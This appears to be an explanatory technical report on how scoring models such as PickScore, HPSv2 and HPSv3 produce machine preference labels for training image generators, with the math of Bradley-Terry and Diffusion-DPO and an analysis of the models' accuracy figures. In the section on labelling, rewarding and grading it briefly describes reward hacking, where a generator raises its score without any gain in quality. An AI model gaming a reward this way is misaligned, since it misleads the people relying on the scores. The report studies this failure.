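# Machine-annotated preference labels from PickScore, HPS and similar scoring models, and the limits of their accuracy

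## What is a machine-annotated preference label?

A machine-annotated preference label is a model's prediction of which of two generated images a person would prefer. Developers of image generators use large numbers of these labels as training data so that people do not have to compare every pair. The models that produce the labels, including PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series, were trained on choices made by people. They also label images that those people may never have seen, and some of the labels are wrong.

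For example, someone typed "luinia airlines with gold logo on the plane tail" into a web app. Two image generators, a beta version of Stable Diffusion XL and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each produced a picture, and the person picked the one from Stable Diffusion XL. The record of this choice is on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. It contains the caption, links to both images, the names of the generators and the judgement, recorded as 1 for the first image and 0 for the second. It doesn't include the person's reason or indicate whether the choice was easy.

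A developer can fill in the same two numbers without the person. PickScore takes the prompt and one image and returns a score, which should be higher for images that people are more likely to prefer. Suppose, using invented scores, that it returns 21.6 for the first airliner and 21.1 for the second. The machine label is then 1 and 0, which agrees with the person's. If the scores were reversed, the label would be 0 and 1, and the record would not show that a person had disagreed.

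The record belongs to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through an app. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The users came through social media and were ordinary people who wanted pictures, not crowd workers. Kirstain and colleagues consider this a strength because the person judging the images also knows what the prompt was meant to convey.

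A *preference pair* is a prompt with two images for it, one of which is to be marked as preferred. PickScore is a *scoring model*, a model trained on human choices to give a number to each image and its prompt. One pair can have labels from several sources. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), each Pick-a-Pic pair has its human label and four machine labels, which come from PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP (a model that measures how well an image matches a text) and a predictor of aesthetic quality.

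### From scores to probabilities

The link between a score and a human choice is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $c$ and two images $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(c,A)$ and $r(c,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of 0.5, as with the two airliners, gives 62 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 21.6 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The size of the difference is the *score margin*.

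Developers also use the formula to train the scoring model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to take many pairs that people have judged and adjust the model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Here $r_w$ is the score of the image that the person chose and $r_l$ is the score of the other. The loss is large when the model gives the rejected image a clearly higher score.

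The formula assumes that each image has one score for everybody, so it can represent disagreement only as a probability near one half. It therefore can't distinguish a pair that leaves everyone undecided from a pair on which people have firm but evenly split preferences.

Hugging Face's *ImageReward* page, which documents another scoring model, lists scores for four example images for a prompt requesting a painting of an ocean with clouds and birds: 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03. Used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the first image a 58 percent chance of beating the second and a 93 percent chance of beating the fourth. A plain machine label records only which image scored higher, so both comparisons enter the training data as identical wins for the first image, even though the first was much closer.

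### How a label reaches the generator

These generators are mostly text-to-image diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the prompt. To train one, developers take a finished image $x_0$, mix in a known sample of noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy image $x_t$ (the timestep $t$ sets how noisy), and have the network predict the noise from $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. The squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$ measures how far the prediction is from the true noise. This training teaches the network what captioned images look like but doesn't explicitly teach it which images people like, so developers add a further stage of training on preferences.

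The older way to run that stage has two parts: fit a reward model to human choices, then use reinforcement learning to push the generator towards high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, skips the separate reward. It trains the generator on the pairs themselves by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right).$$

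Here $x^w$ is the preferred image and $x^l$ the rejected one, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the generator in training assigns to an image, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but the score is now an implicit reward. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that DPO treats $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ as this reward, up to a constant that cancels in the difference between the two images' rewards. An image has a high implicit reward if training has made the generator more likely to produce it.

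Diffusion models raise a difficulty, since nobody can feasibly compute the probability that one of them assigns to a finished image. Wallace and colleagues got round this in a method called Diffusion-DPO, which uses the denoising error as a stand-in. If a model predicts the noise in an image well, that image counts as likely. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, restate the resulting loss:

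$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T\Big(\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,c,t)\|^2 + \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,c,t)\|^2\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

For the preferred image, the terms with a $w$ subtract the frozen copy's error from the error of the generator being trained. The result is negative if training has made the generator better at denoising that image. The terms with an $l$ give the same difference for the rejected image, with the signs reversed. The inner bracket is negative, and the loss low, when the generator has improved more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. The minus sign in front of $\beta T$ then makes the input to $\sigma$ positive. $T$ is the number of diffusion steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, timesteps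 and noise samples.

The factor $\beta$ controls how far the generator may drift from the frozen copy. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss with $\beta$ in place of $\beta T$ and sets it to 2000. At this setting, tiny changes in error have a large effect on the probability. When training starts, the two networks are identical, so the bracket is zero and $\sigma$ gives 50 percent. If the error on the preferred image then falls by 0.0002 and the error on the rejected image rises by 0.0002, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes 0.8 and the probability 69 percent. As the probability nears 100 percent, the pair affects the network less and less.

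In this formula, the label only determines which image gets the $w$ and which gets the $l$. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this by rewriting the loss as binary classification, with the preference label as the target. A wrong label swaps the two letters, so training moves the generator towards the image that people rejected. Chen and colleagues point out that even a correct label only ranks one image above another, and in Pick-a-Pic the preferred image often has visible defects.

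### Why developers replace the annotators

People usually use machine labels because they cost less than human ones. In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) put the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2, the enlarged version of the dataset with about 850,000 preference pairs, at nearly $50,000. They estimate that they could build a machine-labelled dataset of similar scale for about $200. The $50,000 is hard to interpret as wages, because Kirstain and colleagues describe the annotators as unpaid volunteers. Both figures are best treated as rough estimates, but they differ by a factor of about 250, so machine labels would still be much cheaper even if either figure were far off.

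Human labelling is also slow. Annotation for *ImageReward* (2023) took two months and produced 136,892 compared pairs, a little over 2,000 a day. An organisation that runs a popular voting site can collect many more. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a scoring model on about 5 million human votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare the outputs of competing generators. Those votes took almost fourteen months to collect, and few developers have such a site.

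The third reason is that old labels belong to old images. Karthik and colleagues note that the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 measure 512 pixels a side, while most generators of 2024 produced 1,024. A developer who wants to improve a new generator would like labels on that generator's own output, with its own typical faults, and would like fresh ones as the output changes during training. *D-Fusion* (2025) does this with CLIP in place of human judges: the generator makes images, CLIP rates how well they fit their prompts, the generator trains on the result, and the cycle starts again. With human annotators every round would mean another wait. (There are ways to do without annotators of either kind. Chen and colleagues pair real photographs with damaged copies and take the photograph as preferred.)

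### Labelling, rewarding and grading

The same scoring model can serve at three different points in a project, and its mistakes have different effects at each.

A scoring model can label data offline. The images exist before training starts, the model marks the winner of each pair once, and DPO then trains on the fixed labels. Labels made this way are machine-annotated preference labels in the strict sense, and a mistake by the scoring model puts a wrong label in the dataset.

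A scoring model can also supply the reward during training. The generator makes new images, the scoring model scores them immediately, and reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards whatever scored well. Training therefore also rewards the scoring model's mistakes. This can lead to *reward hacking*, where the generator raises its score through features that the scoring model overrates, without a matching gain in human preference. Ban and colleagues saw this when they trained a recent generator, FLUX.2-dev, directly on PickScore. The score kept rising while the actual quality of the images levelled off and then fell.

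Offline labelling reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The generator cannot produce new images to find the scoring model's weak spots, yet Shen and colleagues report reward hacking in DPO training too. They had scoring models choose the best and worst of 16 candidates for each prompt, and picking extremes favours whatever a scoring model overrates.

Finally, a scoring model can evaluate the finished generator, where its errors mislead readers of the results. The risk is greatest when the same model also labelled the training data. *InPO* (2025) relabelled Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore and HPS, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the new labels, and reported higher PickScore and HPS values afterwards. This is good evidence that the generator learned the preferences in the labels, but weak evidence that people would like the images better, because learning any preference peculiar to the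 two scoring models would also raise the scores. As a precaution, *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) never computes win rates with the same score that selected its training examples. Ban and colleagues went further and had people vote on their finished generators' images in blind comparisons.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The reliability of a machine label should depend on whether the scoring model was trained on similar material. An *in-domain set* consists of training pairs whose prompts and images resemble those the scoring model was trained on. The Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs that *InPO* relabelled with PickScore are an example, since PickScore was trained on an earlier version of that dataset.

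An *in-the-wild set* has new prompts, or images from generators not represented in the scoring model's training data. Karthik and colleagues built one by making new images for the Pick-a-Pic prompts with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Cascade and other recent generators. PickScore, one of the five scoring models they used as labellers, dates from 2023 and was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The prompts came from PickScore's training dataset, but many of the images came from generators that were not represented in it.

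"In-domain" and "out-of-domain" are working terms here and have no agreed definition in the literature. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization* uses them in a similar way, calling the Pick-a-Pic v2 test split "in-domain" and the HPS project's test set "out-of-domain", but it applies them to the evaluation of a generator. This report applies them relative to the scoring model, so a set can be in-domain for PickScore and less so for HPSv2, which was trained on a different collection. A set can also be partly in-domain, as Karthik and colleagues' mixture of old prompts and new images shows.

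### Is a 70 percent accurate label 30 percent wrong?

The *accuracy* of a scoring model is the share of test pairs on which it picks the image that the human label marks as preferred. PickScore reached 70.5 percent on Pick-a-Pic's own test set, so about 30 in every 100 of its labels differed from the human ones. Whether those labels are wrong depends on the people who made the test labels.

If the public splits 70 to 30 on each of 100 image pairs, and a test set records one random person's choice for each pair, a scoring model that always picks the more popular image will match about 70 of those choices. Its measured accuracy is about 70 percent, even though all its labels match the *majority label*, the image that most people would choose. About 30 of the human labels record a minority taste, so a developer who replaced the human labels with the model's would have less noisy data.

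If everybody agrees on 100 pairs and a scoring model picks the preferred image in 70 of them, its accuracy is again 70 percent. But this time its *flip rate*, the share of its labels that contradict the majority label, is 30 percent. On those 30 pairs, DPO would push the generator towards the image that nobody prefers.

The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Kirstain and colleagues' human judges matched the users' choices only 68.0 percent of the time, which suggests that people do not all agree on which images in Pick-a-Pic are better. However, the judges did not know what the users had in mind when they wrote their prompts.

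## How do PickScore and the HPS models choose between two images?

PickScore and the HPS models score each image separately and then compare the scores. Developers build these models by taking a large network that already relates images to text and fine-tuning it on human choices. The machine labels therefore depend on what the network could already recognise and on whose choices the developers used.

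### From CLIP to PickScore

PickScore, HPS and HPSv2 all start from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. One of CLIP's two networks, the text encoder, turns a prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the other, the image encoder, turns an image into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned images from the web so that an image's vector is closer in direction to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well an image matches a text.

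An image can match its prompt well without being one that people like. Two images of an airliner with a gold logo on its tail could match the prompt equally well even if one had a bent wing. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, unmodified CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, predicted users' choices only a little better than chance.

Kirstain and colleagues kept CLIP's structure and adjusted its weights. For a prompt $c$ and an image $A$, PickScore computes

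$$r(c,A) = \big(E_{\text{txt}}(c) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(A)\big)\, T.$$

The text and image encoders output the vectors $E_{\text{txt}}(c)$ and $E_{\text{img}}(A)$. Their inner product is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, which equals the cosine of the angle between them if both vectors have length one. The temperature $T$ is a learned multiplier.

The multiplier is needed because the cosines are close together. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the cosines from HPSv2 by 100, and the average scores of twenty generators, some much better than others, still fall between 23 and 29. If PickScore's multiplier is also 100, two images with cosines of 0.220 and 0.214 score 22.0 and 21.4.

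A softmax turns the two scores into probabilities:

$$\hat p_A = \frac{e^{r(c,A)}}{e^{r(c,A)} + e^{r(c,B)}}.$$

With scores of 22.0 and 21.4, $\hat p_A$ is about 0.65 and $\hat p_B$ about 0.35. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(c,A)}$ gives $\sigma(r(c,A) - r(c,B))$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Without the multiplier, the score margin would be 0.006 instead of 0.6, and $\hat p_A$ would be barely above 0.5.

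The machine label for this pair is 1 and 0, and the remaining 0.35 is lost. If the probability is accurate, about 35 people in 100 would choose the other image. A dataset with 100 pairs at this margin would nevertheless record 100 clear wins for the higher-scoring images. (PickScore's output does allow for a tie. When Kirstain and colleagues tested the model, they counted a tie whenever the two probabilities differed by less than a set threshold. Plain machine labels have no such option.)

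### How training sets the scores

During training, a person's choice becomes a target for the two probabilities. The target $p$ is $[1,0]$ if the user preferred the first image, $[0,1]$ if the user preferred the second, and $[0.5,0.5]$ for a tie. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L = \sum_{i} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat p_i).$$

When the user chose an image, one term is zero and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability the model gave that image. For the pair above, the loss is 0.44 if the user preferred the first image, 1.04 if they preferred the second, and only 0.04 if they marked a tie. The loss for a tie is small because the model's probabilities, 0.65 and 0.35, are fairly close to even.

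The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the score margin, which is $\hat p_A - p_A$, the predicted probability minus the target. If the predicted probability is 0.65, a choice of the first image pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.35, a choice of the second pushes it down with a strength of 0.65, and a tie pushes it down with a strength of 0.15. If many users judge similar pairs and 65 percent of them prefer the first image, these pushes balance when the predicted probability is 0.65. A model trained only on single choices can therefore learn something about how divided people are.

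Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, and trained it for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, slightly less than one pass through the training set. The run took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors, and the team did not search for better settings. They measured accuracy on separate validation pairs every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version.

Because one user of the Pick-a-Pic app can produce dozens of comparisons from a single prompt, Kirstain and colleagues also weighted each example by the inverse of its prompt's frequency. A prompt with 60 comparisons then has roughly the same total influence as a prompt with one. Wu and colleagues found that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7 percent of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but account for 34.9 percent of its examples.

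Another version of the loss stayed closer to CLIP's original training by requiring the chosen image to score higher than the images from all the other examples in the batch, as well as its direct rival. Kirstain and colleagues expected this to preserve more of CLIP's general ability, but the resulting model was about five percentage points less accurate. This was probably because most of the added images belonged to other prompts. The model could rank the chosen image above them by matching images to text, which CLIP could already do, without learning the finer distinctions needed to choose between two images for the same prompt.

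PickScore favours attractive images more than CLIP does. Kirstain and colleagues had both models pick the best of 100 images for each of 100 prompts. A separate predictor of aesthetic quality scored PickScore's choice higher on 68.5 percent of the prompts. Where the two models disagreed on validation pairs, PickScore often chose the more pleasing image, sometimes even though it matched the prompt less closely.

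### Whose choices the models learned

The early scoring models are mathematically very similar. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that the KL loss behind PickScore, HPSv2 and a later model called MPS reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss behind ImageReward. The derivation holds only when every pair has a winner, so it doesn't cover PickScore's ties. The models differ more in their base networks and human data.

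| Scoring model | Base network | Human choices | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP-H | 583,747 for training | Web-app users judging images for their own prompts |
| HPS (2023) | CLIP | About 25,000 | Users of Stability AI's Discord channel |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | About 137,000 | Recruited annotators following set criteria |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP-H | 798,090, of which 645,090 for training | Hired annotators |
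| MPS (2024) | CLIP | About 918,000 | Annotators |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B | About 1.52 million for training | Annotators, app users and Midjourney users |

PickScore's training examples came from 4,375 users, who made about 133 judgements each on average, and covered 37,523 prompts. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and Kirstain and colleagues banned those who judged implausibly fast. They also capped the number of interactions at 1,000 and raised the cap from time to time. In a pilot, they tried showing four images with no tie option, two images with no tie option, and two images with a tie option. The last design gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

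The first HPS also learned from people who wanted the pictures. Its developers collected about 25,000 choices covering about 100,000 images, or roughly four images per choice, from the Discord channel of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Picking one image out of four shows that the person preferred it to the other three, but not how those three compare.

Wu and colleagues replaced volunteers with paid contractors for HPSv2. They employed 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers, who had no special training in art. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61 percent were hired. Because Wu and colleagues accepted that preferences are subjective, a candidate whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still pass by explaining them well.

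These people made fewer separate decisions than the figure of 798,090 choices suggests. For each of the 107,515 prompts in the training set, one annotator ranked four images. Each ranking implies six pairwise choices, for a total of 645,090. The six choices can't contradict one another, and an annotator's carelessness or unusual taste may affect all of them. The other 153,000 choices come from the test set, for which ten people ranked the images in each of 400 groups of nine or ten.

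The prompts also differed from Pick-a-Pic's. Most came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts users had written for Stable Diffusion. About 15 percent of DiffusionDB's prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5 percent mention the art site ArtStation, because users believed such words improved the image. Some prompts ask for incompatible styles. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove these modifiers and rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. For example, a prompt for the goddess Isis that listed several painters and both "renaissance" and "hyperrealist" as styles became a short request for a regal depiction of her.

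Cleaning made the prompts easier to judge but moved the data further from what users had wanted. Unlike Pick-a-Pic users, HPSv2 annotators judged images for other people's prompts, from which ChatGPT had removed the requested style. HPSv2 might therefore predict an image's general appeal better than it predicts whether the image suits the person who asked for it.

HPSv2 uses the same base network as PickScore and was trained in almost the same way, for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each. Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. They chose these and other settings with an automatic search for the highest accuracy on HPSv2's own test set, so its accuracy there is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new pairs of the same kind.

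ImageReward is based on BLIP, a different network for images and text. Its annotators compared images from DiffusionDB, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) lists their criteria as alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Kirstain and colleagues call these annotators crowd workers, while Wu and colleagues call them experts. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) is again based on CLIP and splits preference into several dimensions instead of treating it as one overall judgement.

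### HPSv3 and scores with a spread

HPSv3, released in August 2025, replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text). CLIP encodes the prompt and the image separately and combines them only in the final inner product. Qwen2-VL processes them together, which should make it easier to check a detail of the prompt against a detail of the image. A small network then converts its output into a score. Ma and colleagues trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter version on 48 graphics processors, with two passes through about 1.5 million pairs.

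They also changed what a score is. Instead of a single number, HPSv3 gives each image a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_A - r_B)\, \mathcal N(r_A \mid \mu_A, s_A)\, \mathcal N(r_B \mid \mu_B, s_B)\, dr_A\, dr_B.$$

The integral averages the Bradley-Terry probability over every pair of scores the two images might have, giving more weight to likelier pairs. If the means are 2 apart and both spreads are close to zero, the probability of preferring the image with the higher mean is 88 percent, as in the ordinary formula. Spreads of 1 lower it to about 82 percent, and spreads of 3 to about 67 percent.

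The spreads are meant to cope with inconsistent human labels. If an annotator chose the image with the lower mean in this example, the loss would be 2.1 with no spread and 1.1 with spreads of 3. The model can therefore widen the spreads on pairs where labels conflict, without changing the means. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the new loss raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points on four test sets, much less than the larger base network did.

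However, the spreads never change which image wins. The possible differences between the two scores lie symmetrically around $\mu_A - \mu_B$, so the probability that A wins is above 50 percent exactly when $\mu_A$ is larger than $\mu_B$. A developer who uses HPSv3 to label only the winner of each pair therefore relies only on the means. The uncertainty estimate helps train the model, but it isn't included in the resulting dataset unless the developer stores it separately.

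### The data behind HPSv3

Ma and colleagues built HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. It adds images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3, along with 57,759 high-quality photographs. The photographs give the model better examples of very good images than earlier datasets of mostly generated images could. Another 331,955 images came from users of Midjourney, a commercial generator, whose own selections served as labels.

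Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the rest of the new material. To qualify, an annotator had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 sample pairs. The instructions asked annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to consider only how well the image matched the text.

Ma and colleagues then kept the pairs on which people largely agreed, but they give the cut-off as 90 percent agreement in one place and as confidence above 95 percent in another. The two figures may refer to different quantities. One of their examples has a confidence of 0.98 although only 8 of 9 annotators (89 percent) gave the same answer, so confidence can't be the plain share of votes, and that pair would fail a 90 percent vote threshold. Either way, the filter removes most of the pairs that divide people, so HPSv3 learned mainly from clear cases in this part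 of its data.

The full training set is less uniform than the 9-to-19 figure suggests, because only 652,000 of its 1.52 million pairs, about 43 percent, came from the new comparisons. Ma and colleagues added 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's data and 150,000 Midjourney choices. The last 250,000 came from HPSv2's human-labelled dataset. A model with the same design as HPSv3, trained on a small, carefully checked set of pairs, chose which ones to use. Because the training set includes pairs from Pick-a-Pic, that dataset is in-domain for HPSv3 as well as for PickScore.

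### Scoring models of 2026

The 2023 models remain in use although newer ones have overtaken them. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) still reports PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 as measures of quality. Ban and colleagues used PickScore alongside their own model, which they trained on Arena votes about more than 100 generators after removing careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise so that the model would rely less on such surface features.

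*HPSv3++* (2026) updates HPSv3 for a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, with a newer base network and 212,000 image pairs. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, whereas HPSv2's annotators compared images from different generators. Annotators separately judged how well the images followed the text and how good they looked, which gives two sets of labels.

An automatic filter then discarded a human label if it matched neither HPSv3's choice nor that of a general vision-language model. The developers call this rule conservative, but it cut the text-following pairs from 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have recorded real preferences about new images that HPSv3 had not learned, and those would have been the most useful for updating it. The test pairs went through the same filter, so they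 contain fewer cases that HPSv3 gets wrong.

A later stage of training uses unlabelled images to spread the model's scores more widely across the images for one prompt, while labelled pairs keep those scores in line with human choices. The wider spacing makes similar images easier to rank during reinforcement learning. It also raises the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the winners, even though no person has confirmed them. A large score margin from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of human agreement than the formula implies.

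Other recent models use an image generator as the base network. Most current generators remove noise from a *latent*, a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. CLIP and vision-language models need those pixels, but a scoring model built from a generator can score the latent directly, in some cases while it is still noisy. *DiT-Reward* (2026) is built this way and trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It can score finished latents without decoding them if it shares a latent space with the generator that made them.

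Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a model called DiNa-LRM from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3. They added the same random noise to both images of a pair and had the model predict which one people preferred. The more noise there is, the less of either image remains visible, so the formula for the preference probability includes the noise level $t$, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise):

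$$P(A \succ B \mid t,c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(A_t,t,c) - r(B_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{2\,s^2(t)}}\right), \qquad s^2(t) = 2t^2 + 0.01.$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ are the noisy latents. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic function. A lead of 0.5 gives a probability above 99.9 percent on clean latents, 73 percent at $t = 0.4$ and 62 percent at $t = 0.8$. The formula thus prevents the model from assigning high confidence to predictions about very noisy images.

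DiNa-LRM can also score finished images. Liu and colleagues found that it was most accurate when they first added some noise back, at a level between about 0.3 and 0.7, and they use 0.4 by default. They suggest that a moderately noisy latent keeps the meaning of the image while bringing out features that help separate good images from bad, but they did not establish the cause. Overall, DiNa-LRM was slightly less accurate than HPSv3, but when used as a reward for training a generator, it needed about half HPSv3's peak memory.

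These savings matter most in reinforcement learning, where the scoring model runs repeatedly. Someone labelling a fixed dataset gains much less, because each image is scored only once, usually from a file that already contains pixels. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model that scores latents may miss defects visible only in the pixels, and a model made for one generator's latents may not work with another's.

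Models that score an image while it is still being generated also need training labels. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) adds small trainable parts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for a noisy latent at any step. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and attaches a few extra tokens that read its internal state without altering the image. These tokens are trained to reproduce the rankings of an existing model that scores only finished images, so they learn from machine labels, including those that contradict human preference.

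## What do the reported accuracies measure?

PickScore has an accuracy of 70.5 percent on Pick-a-Pic's test set and 79.8 percent on the test set of HPD v2, the dataset behind HPSv2. The nine-point gap comes from the tests, which differ in how they treat ties, who supplies the correct answer, and how much the images in a pair vary in quality.

### How Pick-a-Pic counts ties

Users of the Pick-a-Pic app could declare a tie, so Kirstain and colleagues used a scoring rule that covers ties. A model gets one point if its answer matches the user's, half a point if exactly one of the two answers is a tie, and zero if it picks the image the user rejected. Accuracy is the average score, written as a percentage.

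A model's prediction counts as a tie when its two probabilities differ by less than a threshold. Kirstain and colleagues used the threshold that worked best for each model on the validation set. The three pairs below use invented scores and a threshold of 0.1.

| Scores | Probabilities | Model's answer | User's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0 and 21.4 | 0.65 and 0.35 | First | First | 1 |
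| 21.5 and 21.4 | 0.52 and 0.48 | Tie | Second | 0.5 |
| 20.9 and 21.7 | 0.31 and 0.69 | Second | First | 0 |

The model earns 1.5 points out of 3, an accuracy of 50 percent. Plain machine labels have no ties. If a developer used the same scores to label these pairs, the label for the second pair would favor the first image, and only one label in three would match the user's. So 70.5 percent isn't exactly the share of PickScore's labels that agree with people.

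The rule also explains why guessing scores 56.8 and not 50. Suppose a share $q$ of the users' answers are ties. A model that always answers "tie" earns a full point on those and half a point on the rest:

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

This comes to 56.8 percent if $q$ is 13.6 percent, or 68 ties among 500 test examples. Picking an image at random for every pair would score 50 percent. Kirstain and colleagues' random baseline scored 56.8, so it probably predicted a tie for every pair. The aesthetics predictor also scored exactly 56.8, perhaps because it had so little useful information that the best threshold turned every pair into a tie.

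Even a good model can score higher by sometimes answering "tie". Let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that the user picks the first or the second image, and let $q$ now be the chance of a tie on that pair. Answering "first" earns $a + q/2$ points on average, and answering "tie" earns $q + (a+b)/2$. The first answer is better only when $a - b > q$. If the chance of a tie is 13.6 percent, naming a winner is better only when the user's chance of picking that image is more than 13.6 percentage points higher than the chance of picking the other. Tuning the threshold on validation data moves each model towards this rule.

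### PickScore's "superhuman" result

| | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic (%) | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5 | 13.7 |
| Human experts | 68.0 | 11.2 |
| HPS | 66.7 | 9.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 4.3 |
| CLIP-H | 60.8 | 4.0 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8 | 0 |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it scored 2.5 points higher than human experts. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the users had wanted, and the researchers limit their claim to judges without that knowledge.

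PickScore had no access to the users' intentions either, but it had two advantages over the experts. It was trained on more than half a million choices by users of the same app, so it could learn what those users tended to like. Its threshold for declaring a tie was also tuned to suit the scoring rule. The experts could also answer "tie", but nobody adjusted how readily they did so, and an expert who named a winner in doubtful cases would have lost points that a tuned model kept.

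The test is also small. It has 500 examples, and for an accuracy of 70.5 percent the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.705 \times 0.295}{500}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2 points. (Half points make the true value slightly smaller.) A 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 66.5 to 74.5, which includes the experts' 68.0. The formula suits this test well because Kirstain and colleagues drew each test prompt from a different user and took one example per prompt, so no single person's taste counts many times over.

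Comparing PickScore and the experts on the same examples is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, but it still doesn't establish that PickScore is better. A gap of 2.5 percentage points is about 12 examples. Suppose PickScore and the experts scored differently on only 50 of the 500 examples, with PickScore ahead on 31 and behind on 19. Fifty coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. If they differed on more examples, which seems likely, a lead of 12 would be even weaker evidence. The result does support the view that PickScore is about as good as an uninformed human judge.

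Kirstain and colleagues report a much smaller uncertainty, 0.142, for the 70.5. It measures how much the accuracy varied when they trained PickScore three times with different random seeds. They call it a variance. If it is one, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points. They tested all three versions on the same examples, so it doesn't measure how much the accuracy would change with 500 other users. In a post on Stability AI's website, they give PickScore's accuracy as 70.2, which differs from 70.5 by one or two test examples.

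The larger gaps in the table, such as PickScore's 9.7-point lead over CLIP-H, are too big to be sampling error. PickScore's 3.8-point lead over HPS is less certain, and HPS's accuracy can't be distinguished from that of the human experts.

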